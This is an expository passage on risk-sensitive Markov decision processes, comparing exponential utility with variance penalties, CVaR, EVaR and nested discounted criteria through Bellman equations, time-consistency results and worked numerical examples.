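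Their score for a policy is ρ − θψ, where ρ is the average reward per step and ψ is the variance of individual rewards. They derive it from the expansion above, with θ = α/2. But the expansion contains the variance of the total return, which also depends on the correlations between rewards at different steps, and ψ leaves these out.

The example has two states with two actions in each:

| State and action | If the agent stays in the state | If it moves to the other state |
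|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | reward 6, probability 0.7 | reward −5, probability 0.3 |
| State 1, action 2 | reward 5, probability 0.9 | reward 68, probability 0.1 |
| State 2, action 1 | reward 12, probability 0.6 | reward 7, probability 0.4 |
| State 2, action 2 | reward 12, probability 0.9 | reward −2, probability 0.1 |

Policy (1, 2) takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the next table, the average reward, single-reward variance and penalised score are from Gosavi and colleagues, who set θ = 0.15. The last two columns, calculated from the same rewards and probabilities with α = 2θ = 0.3, show the long-run growth per step in the total reward's variance and entropic certainty equivalent.

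| Policy | Average reward | Variance of single rewards | Penalised score | Variance of total, per step | Certainty equivalent, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5.83 | 30.1 | 1.31 | 24.5 | 3.72 |
| (1, 2) | 8.63 | 31.3 | 3.93 | 80.9 | 1.89 |
| (2, 1) | 11.04 | 287.2 | −32.05 | 262.9 | 5.35 |
| (2, 2) | 10.95 | 187.5 | −17.18 | 164.3 | 5.35 |

A risk-neutral agent chooses (2, 1). An agent with a variance penalty chooses (1, 2), which ranks last under exponential utility. Under (2, 1) the agent never receives less than 5 at any step, whereas under (1, 2) it sometimes loses 5 or 2. The variance-penalised agent avoids (2, 1) because the occasional reward of 68 raises the variance.

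This is another case of the free-gift problem. If the reward of 68 fell to 12, the score of policy (2, 2) would rise from −17.18 to about 5.60, making it the best policy, and the agent would switch to action 2 in state 1.

Correlations between rewards also affect the choice of policy. Under (1, 2), low rewards come in runs, because after a reward of −2 the agent is in state 1, where it averages only 2.7 per step. The variance of the total reward therefore grows by 80.9 per step, compared with a single-reward variance of 31.3. Penalising this variance growth rate for each policy, instead of the single-reward variance, would select (1, 1).

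With less risk aversion, the variance penalty and exponential utility agree. At θ = 0.01 and α = 0.02, both choose (2, 2). A θ of 0.15 is too large for the approximation to hold when one reward is 68. Exponential utility is also extreme at α = 0.3, where its value of 5.35 for the two best policies comes almost entirely from the possibility that the agent stays in state 1 and never receives the 68.

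The method works on small problems. It subtracts θ(r − ρ)² from each reward r and then learns action values by repeated sampling, with no exponentials. In simulation it found policy (1, 2), the best policy by the method's own score, in about eight seconds. It also found the best-scoring policy in four variants where steps take different lengths of time. To keep the estimates bounded, Gosavi and colleagues multiply the value of the next state by 0.99, and they assume that a factor this close to 1 leaves the best policy unchanged. They prove that the estimates stay bounded, but not that they converge. The method is numerically stable, but it optimises a different objective from exponential utility. It is a reasonable substitute only when no reward exceeds the average by much relative to 1/α and rewards at different steps are nearly uncorrelated.

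### Logarithmic and power utility

Under logarithmic utility, u(x) = log x, or power utility, u(x) = x^(1−k)/(1 − k) with k positive and not equal to 1, a person always prefers more to less and would risk the same fraction of their wealth on a given investment whether rich or poor. Changing the currency doesn't change their choices, so k is easier to reuse across problems than α.

For an agent with no other wealth, logarithmic utility values lottery A at 722 and lottery B at 800, while power utility with k = 2 values them at 500 and 776. Both utilities need positive returns. Under logarithmic utility, the same agent values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 0, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a negative total has no logarithm. These utilities suit an investor who can't lose more than the initial stake, but not a robot that collects penalties along the way.

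Risk aversion that depends on wealth also makes computation harder, because the best action then depends on the reward collected so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that concave utility functions generally require this running total as an extra state variable, and that exponential utility is one of the few exceptions.

### Value at risk, CVaR and EVaR

Practitioners in finance often look only at the worst part of the distribution. Choose a level q, such as 5% or 20%. There are three common measures, given here for returns, so that larger is better:

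- Value at risk (VaR) is the q-quantile, the smallest x for which the chance of a return of x or less is at least q.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction q of cases.
- Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is the lowest mean return over all alternative distributions Q with KL(Q, P) no greater than log(1/q).

At the same level, VaR is never below CVaR, and CVaR is never below EVaR. At q = 20%, they give three different answers about the two lotteries:

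| | Lottery A | Lottery B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 900 | 500 | A |
| CVaR | 500 | 500 | neither |
| EVaR | 208 | 500 | B |

VaR ignores the payment of 100 because its probability is only 10%. CVaR includes it but weights the worst 20% of cases equally, so an even split between 100 and 900 within that 20% counts the same as a certain 500. EVaR gives extra weight to the 100. An agent that cares about how bad the worst cases are, as well as their average, could therefore prefer EVaR or exponential utility to CVaR.

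VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so together they have a VaR of −100. CVaR and EVaR avoid this problem. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classes CVaR and EVaR as coherent, but not VaR. Doubling a position therefore doubles its CVaR and EVaR, unlike its entropic certainty equivalent.

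The level q is also easier to explain than α. It has no units, and a manager can understand "the average of the worst 5% of years". But CVaR does not depend on outcomes above its tail. At q = 10%, lottery A has a CVaR of 100 whether its top prize is 900 or 9 million. The free gift has a value of zero under all three measures at any level up to 50%, so the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

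CVaR is hard to optimise over many steps because the best action can depend on the reward already collected. Several published algorithms address this by adding a risk level to the state and adjusting it at each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that the popular versions for CVaR and EVaR can return suboptimal policies, despite claims that they were exact. A similar method for VaR is correct.

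EVaR has another route, through exponential utility. Write C_α(R) for the entropic certainty equivalent with coefficient α. Then

EVaR = supremum over α > 0 of { C_α(R) − log(1/q)/α }.

An algorithm can find the best policy for each of many values of α, subtract log(1/q)/α from its certainty equivalent, and keep the policy with the highest result. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, recommend EVaR because it keeps most of the computational advantages of exponential utility and its value is easier to interpret. However, the algorithm must solve many problems instead of one. The chosen α also depends on the gamble. At q = 20% it is about 0.005 for lottery A, but for lottery B the result keeps rising towards 500 as α grows, so no finite α maximises it.

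*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* proves that only finitely many policies are optimal over the whole range of α, as in the taxi driver example. Its algorithm finds the values of α at which the best policy changes, which avoids solving the problem again at every point on a fine grid. A designer who wants a good VaR or CVaR can then evaluate only those policies. The chosen policy may fall short of the optimum for CVaR, but it depends only on the current state and time step, and the method performed well on an inventory problem.

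## Why can it be optimised one step at a time?

An agent with exponential utility can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state, without needing to know how much it has already earned. This works because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each reward contributes a separate factor. The problems here have a known model, a finite number of steps and no discounting.

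### The Bellman equation in two forms

Let Z_n(s) be the expected value of exp(−αR) when the agent is in state s with n steps left and follows a fixed policy. This is the exponential value function. The return is the next reward, r, plus the return R′ from the next state onward, so

exp(−α(r + R′)) = exp(−αr) · exp(−αR′).

By the tower rule of probability, the agent can average this product in two stages: first over everything that happens after the next state s′, and then over s′ itself. Write p(s′) for the chance that the policy's action leads from s to s′, and r(s, s′) for the reward on the way. Once s′ is known, the first factor is fixed. By the Markov assumption, the average of the second factor depends only on s′ and the number of steps left, so it is Z_{n−1}(s′). Averaging over s′ then gives

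Z_n(s) = Σ p(s′) exp(−αr(s, s′)) Z_{n−1}(s′), with Z₀(s) = 1.

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The usual one for expected returns adds the next reward to the next value, while the one for exponential utility multiplies them.

Now let C_n(s) = −(1/α) log Z_n(s) be the certainty equivalent of the remaining return. Substituting Z = exp(−αC) gives the second form:

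C_n(s) = −(1/α) log Σ p(s′) exp(−α(r(s, s′) + C_{n−1}(s′))), with C₀(s) = 0.

The agent can therefore treat the uncertain future after s′ as a guaranteed reward of C_{n−1}(s′), leaving a one-step gamble. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but they behave differently in finite-precision arithmetic and when an agent estimates them from samples.

The best policy chooses the action in each state that minimises the right-hand side of the first equation, or equivalently maximises the right-hand side of the second. The agent can choose separately in each state because every weight p(s′) exp(−αr) is positive or zero, so lowering Z in a later state can never raise it in an earlier one. Variance lacks this property, since reducing the variance of the return from a later state can increase the variance from an earlier one.

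Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because it gives an average of the actions' Z values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value. At least one optimal policy is therefore deterministic and depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

### Backward induction on a small tree

Take α = 0.01 and a problem with two steps. In the first step the agent chooses between two actions:

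- Action A has an even chance of paying 0 and leading to state M, or paying 50 and leading to state N.
- Action B pays 10 and always leads to state M.

In state M, the agent chooses between a sure 40 and an even chance of 0 or 100. In state N, it chooses between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 30. Backward induction starts with these last choices.

| Choice | Z | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
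| State M: sure 40 | 0.670 | 40 |
| State M: 0 or 100 | 0.684 | 38.0 |
| State N: sure 10 | 0.905 | 10 |
| State N: 0 or 30 | 0.870 | 13.9 |
| First step: action A | 0.599 | 51.2 |
| First step: action B | 0.607 | 50 |

The agent takes the sure 40 in M and the gamble in N, so the two states have Z values of 0.670 and 0.870. For action A, the Bellman equation then gives

½ × 1 × 0.670 + ½ × exp(−0.5) × 0.870 ≈ 0.599.

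Although action A's first reward is uncertain, A is better than B because the smaller reward leads to the better state. A risk-neutral agent would choose B and then gamble in M, for an average of 60.

Under the chosen policy, the return R is 40 with probability ½, 50 with probability ¼ and 80 with probability ¼. Averaging exp(−0.01R) over this whole distribution again gives 0.599.

In a larger problem, backward induction takes far less work than comparing whole policies. The taxi driver has three choices in two of the towns and two in the other, so there are 18 rules for each trip and about 3.6 trillion policies for ten trips. Backward induction evaluates eight choices per trip, or 80 in total. For problems with too many states to visit, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same recursion in a search that concentrates on the most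 promising actions. They prove that the search's estimate converges to the optimal value.

### Why past winnings drop out

Suppose the agent reaches state M having already collected a reward of w. Under exponential utility, this multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor, exp(−αw), so the sure 40 is better for every w.

Under logarithmic utility, the choice depends on w. With 10 banked, the sure option gives a total of 50. The gamble gives 10 or 110, and its certainty equivalent is √(10 × 110), or about 33, so the agent takes the sure 40. With 1,000 banked, the sure option gives 1,040 and the gamble is worth √(1,000 × 1,100), or about 1,049, so the agent gambles. The agent is indifferent at w = 80, where both options are worth 120.

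An agent with logarithmic utility can still use backward induction if it treats the running total as part of the state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for any continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. They work with bounded, positive costs, under technical conditions that always hold when there are finitely many states and actions, and treat rewards in the same way. If y is the total so far, the equations are

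V₀(s, y) = u(y) and V_n(s, y) = max over actions of Σ p(s′) V_{n−1}(s′, y + r(s, s′)).

The agent receives no reward along the way in this larger problem. It only updates y, and collects u(y) at the end.

For exponential utility, the extra variable separates out. Minimising the expected value of exp(−α(y + R)) gives a value function of the form exp(−αy) Z_n(s). This is true at the end, where Z₀ = 1. If it is true with n − 1 steps left, each action's score with n steps left is

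Σ p(s′) exp(−α(y + r)) Z_{n−1}(s′) = exp(−αy) Σ p(s′) exp(−αr) Z_{n−1}(s′),

so y changes the scores of all actions by the same factor and can't affect the choice.

The amount of computation needed to track y depends on how many totals are possible. It stays manageable when all rewards are small integers, as in the mean-variance problem. But if each step gives one of two rewards, and those rewards differ from step to step, the number of possible totals can double with every step and exceed a million after 20 steps.

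In some problems, other utilities don't need the extra variable either. Bäuerle and Rieder consider a gambler who repeatedly bets a fraction of their capital and either wins or loses the stake. Under power utility, the best fraction is the same for any capital and any number of games left. For example, if utility is the square root of final capital and the chance of winning each game is 60%, the gambler should always bet about 38% of their capital. Under exponential utility with α = 0.01, a gambler who could borrow freely would instead bet a fixed amount of about 20 every time. The power-utility result depends on rewards that scale with capital, whereas exponential utility makes the running total unnecessary in any undiscounted MDP.

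### Which criteria allow backward induction?

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only expected return and exponential utility have this property in general. They consider finite-horizon, undiscounted MDPs and an idealised algorithm that stores the full distribution of the return from every state. The algorithm works backwards, picking the action whose return distribution scores best in each state. A criterion has the property if this procedure achieves the best possible score from every state, at every step and in every such MDP. They also assume that the score is continuous, meaning that small changes in the distribution, measured by the average gap between corresponding quantiles, change the score only slightly.

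Under these assumptions, a criterion can be optimised one step at a time only if it ranks returns in the same way as expected return or exponential utility with some nonzero α. Its score can be any increasing transformation of either one, because that leaves the ranking unchanged.

The proof derives two necessary conditions. The first is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. If it did, backward induction could choose wrongly in an MDP that leads by chance either to a choice between the first two lotteries or to the third, because it makes that choice without regard to the third lottery. Together with continuity, independence implies that the criterion is an expected utility.

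The second condition is that adding the same sure amount to two lotteries must not reverse the preference between them. Logarithmic utility violates this condition. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 and then reaches state M. Backward induction ignores the 1,000 when it evaluates M, so it selects the sure 40, although the gamble has higher expected utility once the 1,000 is included.

For an expected utility, this second condition amounts to translation invariance, which only linear and exponential utilities have.

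The theorem covers algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns, so storing more information about the future can't make backward induction exact for CVaR or logarithmic utility. The theorem doesn't rule out adding information about the past to the state, as Bäuerle and Rieder do. Its continuity assumption excludes the worst possible outcome as a criterion, because adding a disaster with a tiny probability changes the worst outcome abruptly. Backward induction does optimise that criterion, which is the limit of exponential utility as α goes to infinity.

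Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, because optimisation requires the agent to rank actions by a single score at every step. For a fixed policy, Sobel's recursion calculates the variance of the return R. More generally, Marthe and colleagues show that backward recursion can calculate the expected values of exp(−αR), R exp(−αR), R² exp(−αR) and so on, up to any chosen power of R.

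### Time consistency

A criterion is time-consistent if an agent that is certain to prefer plan X to plan Y tomorrow also prefers X today. CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of cases, can violate this.

Suppose a coin toss comes first. Plan X pays 0 after tails and 100 after heads. Plan Y gives an even chance of −1 or 100 after tails, and an even chance of 99 or 100 after heads. An agent that uses CVaR at the 50% level values the plans as follows.

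| | After tails | After heads | Before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Plan Y | −1 | 99 | 49 |

Before the toss, the worst half of Y's outcomes consists of −1 and 99, which average 49. The agent therefore chooses Y, and regrets it however the coin lands. Exponential utility can't produce this reversal, because Z before the toss is the average of Z after tails and after heads, so a plan with a lower Z in both cases also has a lower Z before the toss.

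Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that exponential utility is essentially the only time-consistent criterion of a certain kind. They consider bounded payoffs in a model where new, independent randomness arrives in every period. Stated for certainty equivalents, their assumptions are:

- A payoff of zero is worth zero, and a payoff that is never smaller than another is worth at least as much.
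- Adding an amount that the agent already knows raises the value by that amount.
- The value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff.
- A payoff that has some chance of a loss and no chance of a gain is worth less than zero.
- The value at the start is the same if the agent replaces the payoff with its certainty equivalent at any later time.

The last assumption is time consistency. Together, the assumptions imply that the value at each time is −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)], where X is the final payoff and the expectation uses the information available at that time. The coefficient α can be negative, zero, positive or infinite. Zero gives the expected payoff, and infinity gives the worst case. If the agent must also favour diversification, α can't be negative.

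The original proof uses infinitely many periods. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough.

The result depends on the assumption about known amounts. Kupper and Schachermayer prove in a separate theorem that, without it, every continuous, strictly increasing utility function gives a time-consistent certainty equivalent for the final total. An agent with logarithmic utility that keeps track of its total can therefore carry out its original plan without regret. Murray and colleagues call exponential utility the only time-consistent utility apart from the plain expectation, which is correct for a value function that counts only future rewards but not for expected utility in general.

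The assumption that only the final distribution matters is also strong, because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. Beiglböck and colleagues show that many other time-consistent criteria become available if the value can depend on this timing. These criteria apply a one-step risk measure repeatedly, starting from the end. With CVaR at the 50% level, this nested calculation values plan X at 0 and plan Y at −1 before the toss, which agrees with the agent's later preferences. However, if all the uncertainty in Y were resolved at the end instead of in two stages, its value would be 49, with the same chances of each payoff.

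Exponential utility gives the same value whether we apply it once to the total return or at each step in a nested calculation. Optimising the nested calculation therefore optimises the utility of the total return. This equivalence fails once later rewards are discounted.

### The growth rate over many steps

In the 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson also treat problems that continue indefinitely. The total return may then grow without limit, so they compare policies by how much the certainty equivalent grows per step.

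For a fixed policy, let p_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and r_ij the reward for that move. Define a matrix Q with entries

Q_ij = p_ij exp(−αr_ij).

Q is the transition matrix with each probability multiplied by the exponential of that transition's reward. The Bellman equation for Z is a matrix multiplication, Z_n = QZ_{n−1}, so Z_n = QⁿZ₀, where Z₀ is a column of ones.

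Suppose that every state can eventually be reached from every other, and that the process isn't locked into a repeating cycle. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then guarantees that Q has a largest eigenvalue λ, which is positive, and a matching eigenvector v with positive entries, so that Qv = λv. After many multiplications, Z_n is nearly proportional to v, and each further step multiplies it by almost exactly λ. The growth rate of Z is therefore log λ, and the certainty equivalent grows by

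g = −(1/α) log λ

per step, whatever the starting state.

The two-state example from Gosavi and colleagues, with α = 0.3, shows the calculation. Under policy (1, 2), the agent in state 1 stays with probability 0.7 for a reward of 6, or moves for a reward of −5. In state 2, it stays with probability 0.9 for a reward of 12, or moves for a reward of −2. The entries of Q are

Q₁₁ = 0.7 exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.116, Q₁₂ = 0.3 exp(1.5) ≈ 1.345,

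Q₂₁ = 0.1 exp(0.6) ≈ 0.182, Q₂₂ = 0.9 exp(−3.6) ≈ 0.025.

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.140λ − 0.242 = 0, and the larger one is about 0.567. The certainty equivalent therefore grows by −log(0.567)/0.3, or about 1.89, per step.

The eigenvector gives the difference in value between the two starting states. Its first entry is about 2.98 times its second, so over a long run, starting in state 2 is worth about log(2.98)/0.3 ≈ 3.64 more than starting in state 1.

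Howard and Matheson use these relative values to improve the policy. Set the relative value of state 1 to 0 and that of state 2 to 3.64. Then score each action by the certainty equivalent of its next reward plus the relative value of the next state:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.89 | 5.35 |
| State 2 | 9.70 | 5.53 |

The agent should switch actions in both states, which gives policy (2, 1). This policy has a growth rate of 5.35 per step. Repeating the calculation with the new relative values does not change the policy, so it is optimal. This procedure is called policy iteration.

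If some states can't be reached from others, the growth rate can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose state 1 gives no reward and has a 50% chance at each step of leading to state 2, which gives a reward of 10 per step forever. The long-run average reward is 10 per step from either state. But an agent starting in state 1 has a (½)ⁿ chance of still being there after n steps, with a return of zero. Z_n is therefore at least (½)ⁿ, and the certainty equivalent per step is at most log(2)/α. With α = 1, this bound is about 0.69, compared with 10 for an agent that starts in state 2. With α = 0.05, the bound is above 10 and has no effect, so the certainty equivalent grows by 10 per step from both states.

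## What changes when later rewards are discounted?

Discounting makes an agent with exponential utility less averse to later risks than to earlier ones. Its best policy can therefore change over time, even when the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. The agent can keep a single fixed policy by treating later risks more severely, or by dropping the discount factor and modelling the end of the process directly. Both approaches change the objective and can change which policy is best.

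The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward relative to the one before it:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps from now counts about 12% as much as the same reward now. The discount factor γ can represent interest, impatience or a chance that the process ends early. It also keeps the return R finite when the process never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, R can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

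### The shrinking coefficient

Let R′ be the discounted return from the next state onward, so that R = r + γR′. Then

exp(−αR) = exp(−αr) · exp(−(αγ)R′).

The second factor scores R′ with the coefficient αγ instead of α. Write Z(s, α) for the exponential value function at coefficient α. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation becomes

Z(s, α) = Σ p(s′) exp(−αr(s, s′)) Z(s′, αγ),

and in units of reward it is

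C(s, α) = −(1/α) log Σ p(s′) exp(−α(r(s, s′) + γC(s′, αγ))).

The values at α depend on those at αγ, which depend on those at αγ², and so on without end. After t steps the effective coefficient is αγ^t.

The coefficient shrinks because discounting makes later gambles smaller, and exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral for small gambles. Discounting by t steps multiplies a gamble's mean by γ^t but its variance by γ^(2t). The risk penalty, roughly α/2 times the variance, therefore decays at twice the exponential rate of the mean.

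### Policies that change and then settle

Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the agent still doesn't need to remember its past rewards. Some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time step, though it may have to use the time step. Jaquette had shown in 1976 that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps, meaning that it uses the same rule at every step from then on.

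Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, illustrate both facts with a repeated lottery, based on an idea of Jaquette's. Every second step, the agent chooses one of three ways to play for a prize of 7, which arrives one step later:

- pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize
- pay nothing for a 50% chance
- receive 1 and have a 20% chance.

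With α = 1 and γ = 0.95, each lottery adds the following amount to the certainty equivalent at the start.

| Lottery | Effective coefficient | Pay 1 | Pay nothing | Receive 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| 4th | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 5th | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10th | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The agent should take the sure 1 in the first four lotteries and pay for the better odds from the fifth onward. This plan is worth about 22.8, while the best stationary policy, always paying, is worth 21.4.

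The agent has to keep track of its shrinking coefficient to carry out the plan. If it instead solves the problem again before each lottery with α = 1, the first row of the table always applies and it takes the sure 1 every time. It never makes the planned switch, and this behaviour is worth only 15.6 by its original criterion.

The policy settles because one stationary policy is optimal for every sufficiently small coefficient. For a fixed policy, E[exp(−αR)] has a convergent power series in α. Two such functions are either identical or equal at only finitely many points of any bounded interval. There are finitely many stationary policies, so their ranking stays the same over some range of coefficients just above zero. A similar argument, possibly with a smaller range, shows that departing from the best of them for a step doesn't help. Since αγ^t tends to zero, it enters this range after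 finitely many steps and stays there. Bäuerle and colleagues wrote a new proof because they couldn't verify parts of Jaquette's 1973 proof, and they found that one of its inequalities fails as stated. The result doesn't extend to infinitely many states, where the best policy may never settle.

The agent eventually settles on a policy that maximises the expected discounted return. If several policies tie, it settles on the one with the lowest variance, then the highest third moment, and so on. But it may take a long time to get there. In the lottery problem, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.995 delays the switch until the fortieth lottery instead of the fifth. The delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which fits the undiscounted problem, where always taking the sure 1 gives the highest growth rate at α = 1.

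### Planning to a finite horizon

The number of steps before the policy settles is usually unknown, so an algorithm needs a stopping point. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) defines a value function with a different coefficient at each time step. Its algorithm fixes a horizon T, assumes the agent maximises expected return from then on, and works backwards from the resulting values with the coefficients αγ^(T−1), …, αγ, α. This approximates the optimal policy in polynomial time.

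Thoppe and colleagues object that the risk-neutral continuation ignores the risk aversion that remains at step T. The resulting loss is easy to bound. If a return always lies in an interval of width w, Hoeffding's lemma implies that its certainty equivalent is at most αw²/8 below its mean. At step T the coefficient is αγ^T, and discounting the loss back to the start multiplies it by another γ^T. The plan therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

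αγ^(2T) w²/8,

where w is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, divided by 1 − γ.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a horizon of 34 steps guarantees a loss below 0.01. Ignoring all rewards after the horizon would require 66 steps for the same guarantee. In the lottery problem, a horizon of four steps makes the agent switch after two lotteries instead of four, so it loses about 0.38 out of 22.8. A horizon of eight steps gives the exact optimum.

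So the approximation is accurate if the agent can plan far enough ahead, but it needs a model of the transition probabilities and a separate decision rule for every step before T.

### Keeping the coefficient fixed

Porteus proposed a different recursion in 1975, which uses the same coefficient at every step:

N(s) = −(1/α) log Σ p(s′) exp(−α(r(s, s′) + γN(s′))).

The only change is that the next state's value is N(s′), computed with α, instead of C(s′, αγ). This criterion is called nested because each value contains a certainty equivalent of later certainty equivalents. The static criterion applies a single certainty equivalent to the whole discounted return. The two are identical when γ = 1.

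The nested equation has exactly one solution because each update brings any two guesses for N closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. By translation invariance, raising every next-state value by d raises the right-hand side by exactly γd, and a higher next-state value never lowers it. After one update, the guesses therefore differ by at most γd, even when the update chooses the best action in each state. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it from any starting guess converges to the same solution. At γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the error at least a hundredfold.

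Thoppe and colleagues prove the contraction for values of state–action pairs, and Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove it for both risk-averse and risk-seeking coefficients. The best policy under the nested criterion is stationary, and an agent needs only one value for each state–action pair. These properties make the criterion convenient for learning, and both papers build learning algorithms on it.

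In exponential form, with Y = exp(−αN), the nested equation is

Y(s) = Σ p(s′) exp(−αr(s, s′)) Y(s′)^γ.

Discounting now appears as a power. Policy evaluation is no longer the matrix multiplication that gave the growth rate in the undiscounted problem.

The power also shows how the two criteria are related. For a fixed stationary policy, the static criterion averages exp(−αγR′), which is exp(−αR′) raised to the power γ. The nested criterion averages first and then takes the power. Since x^γ is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

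E[exp(−αR′)^γ] ≤ (E[exp(−αR′)])^γ.

Thoppe and colleagues apply this inequality at every step to prove that the nested value of exp(−αR) is at least the static one, so the nested certainty equivalent is at most the static certainty equivalent. Among stationary policies, the nested optimum maximises this lower bound, which isn't the same as maximising the static certainty equivalent itself.

### Two agents facing a rare disaster

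The earlier two-state problem from Thoppe and colleagues shows how much more cautious the nested criterion can be. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading permanently to a state with value −100 at γ = 0.9. A risk-neutral agent narrowly prefers the risky action, which has an expected discounted return of 0.917, compared with 0.826 for the safe action.

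For the nested criterion, the paper sets the coefficient that multiplies the next state's value, αγ, to 0.1, so α is 1/9. Playing safe forever is worth 0. Taking the risk once is worth

1 − 9 log(0.99 × exp(0) + 0.01 × exp(10)) ≈ −47.59.

The 1% chance contributes about 220 to the sum inside the logarithm, and the 99% chance contributes 0.99. The nested agent faces the same calculation at every step, so it never takes the risk.

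A static agent with α = 1/9 also begins by playing safe, and it assigns the same value, −47.59, to taking the risk once. But its coefficient shrinks by 10% per step, falling to about 0.002 after 38 steps, and from then on the agent always takes the risky action. A disaster at step 39 is just as severe when it happens, but discounted back to the start, it is a loss of less than 2.

The better behaviour depends on what the discounting represents. An investor who discounts at the market interest rate may reasonably worry less about a distant loss, because a small sum set aside today would cover it. A designer who wants a robot to stay equally careful every day would probably prefer the nested criterion.

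### When the nested optimum is the wrong static policy

Thoppe and colleagues also construct a problem in which the nested criterion selects the worse of two stationary policies by the static criterion. At every second step, the agent chooses between two actions:

- Action A pays nothing now and has a 50% chance of paying 4 at the next step.
- Action B pays 0.5 now and has a 25% chance of paying 4 at the next step.

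The agent then returns to the same choice. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the two stationary policies have the following values.

| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted return | 99.5 | 74.9 |
| Static certainty equivalent | 59.9 | 51.9 |
| Nested certainty equivalent | 33.9 | 39.3 |

At the full coefficient of 1, action B is better, so the nested agent chooses it every time. The best plan under the static criterion starts with B but later switches to A, when A's higher average matters more. Making γ larger doesn't remove the disagreement. The paper proves that the nested criterion selects B for every γ below 1, while the advantage of always choosing A under the static criterion grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

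The criteria converge in some cases. Thoppe and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and that every stationary policy eventually reaches a state where rewards stop. They prove that the optimal values of exp(−αR) over stationary policies then differ by at most 1 − γ times a constant that bounds the expected time before the rewards stop. In the example with actions A and B, the process never stops, so a small difference at each step can accumulate. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy and γ, the gap between the two certainty equivalents is at most proportional to α when α is small.

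The nested value also depends on when the agent learns an outcome, even if the payment date is fixed. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 100 or nothing ten steps from now, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. If the agent sees the result at the next step, the nested value is 15.9. If it sees the result only when the payment is due, the value is 13.2, because the agent applies its full risk aversion to the undiscounted prize and discounts afterwards. The static value is 15.9 in both cases. Su and colleagues consider this dependence on timing a serious obstacle to interpreting nested risk measures in general.

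### Discounting and random termination

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat the discount factor γ as the probability that a process continues for another step. This interpretation is exact for a risk-neutral agent. Suppose the agent receives r at every step, and after each step the process continues with probability γ. The expected total is r + γr + γ²r + …, which equals the discounted return when the process never ends.

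Discounting and random termination differ once risk matters. With discounting, the return in this example is always r/(1 − γ), so its certainty equivalent is the same for every α. With random termination, the total reward depends on how long the process lasts. Su and colleagues find that, at γ = 0.9, the certainty equivalent falls as α rises only in the model with termination.

Take a cost of 0.2 per step. Both models have an average total of −2. With termination, the number of steps is random, and

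E[exp(−αR)] = 0.1 exp(0.2α)/(1 − 0.9 exp(0.2α)).

At α = 0.5 this is about 20.7, so the certainty equivalent is −log(20.7)/0.5, or about −6.06. If the agent could leave at the start for a reward of −3, it should leave in the model with termination but stay in the discounted model. An agent that uses γ as a substitute for termination ignores the risk that the negative rewards will continue for a long time.

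Su and colleagues therefore recommend modelling termination directly and maximising the certainty equivalent of the undiscounted total reward. They add a final state with no further rewards and assume that every stationary policy eventually reaches it. Their results allow gains and losses in the same problem, whereas earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign.

Without discounting, α stays the same at every step. For a fixed policy, let B be the matrix of transition probabilities between the non-final states, each multiplied by exp(−αr) for that transition, and let b contain the corresponding terms for transitions to the final state. Then

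Z = b + BZ, so Z = (I − B)⁻¹b,

provided that the largest eigenvalue of B is below 1. Otherwise the certainty equivalent is minus infinity. When the optimal value is finite, a stationary policy achieves it. The agent can find this policy by repeated updates, policy iteration or linear programming.

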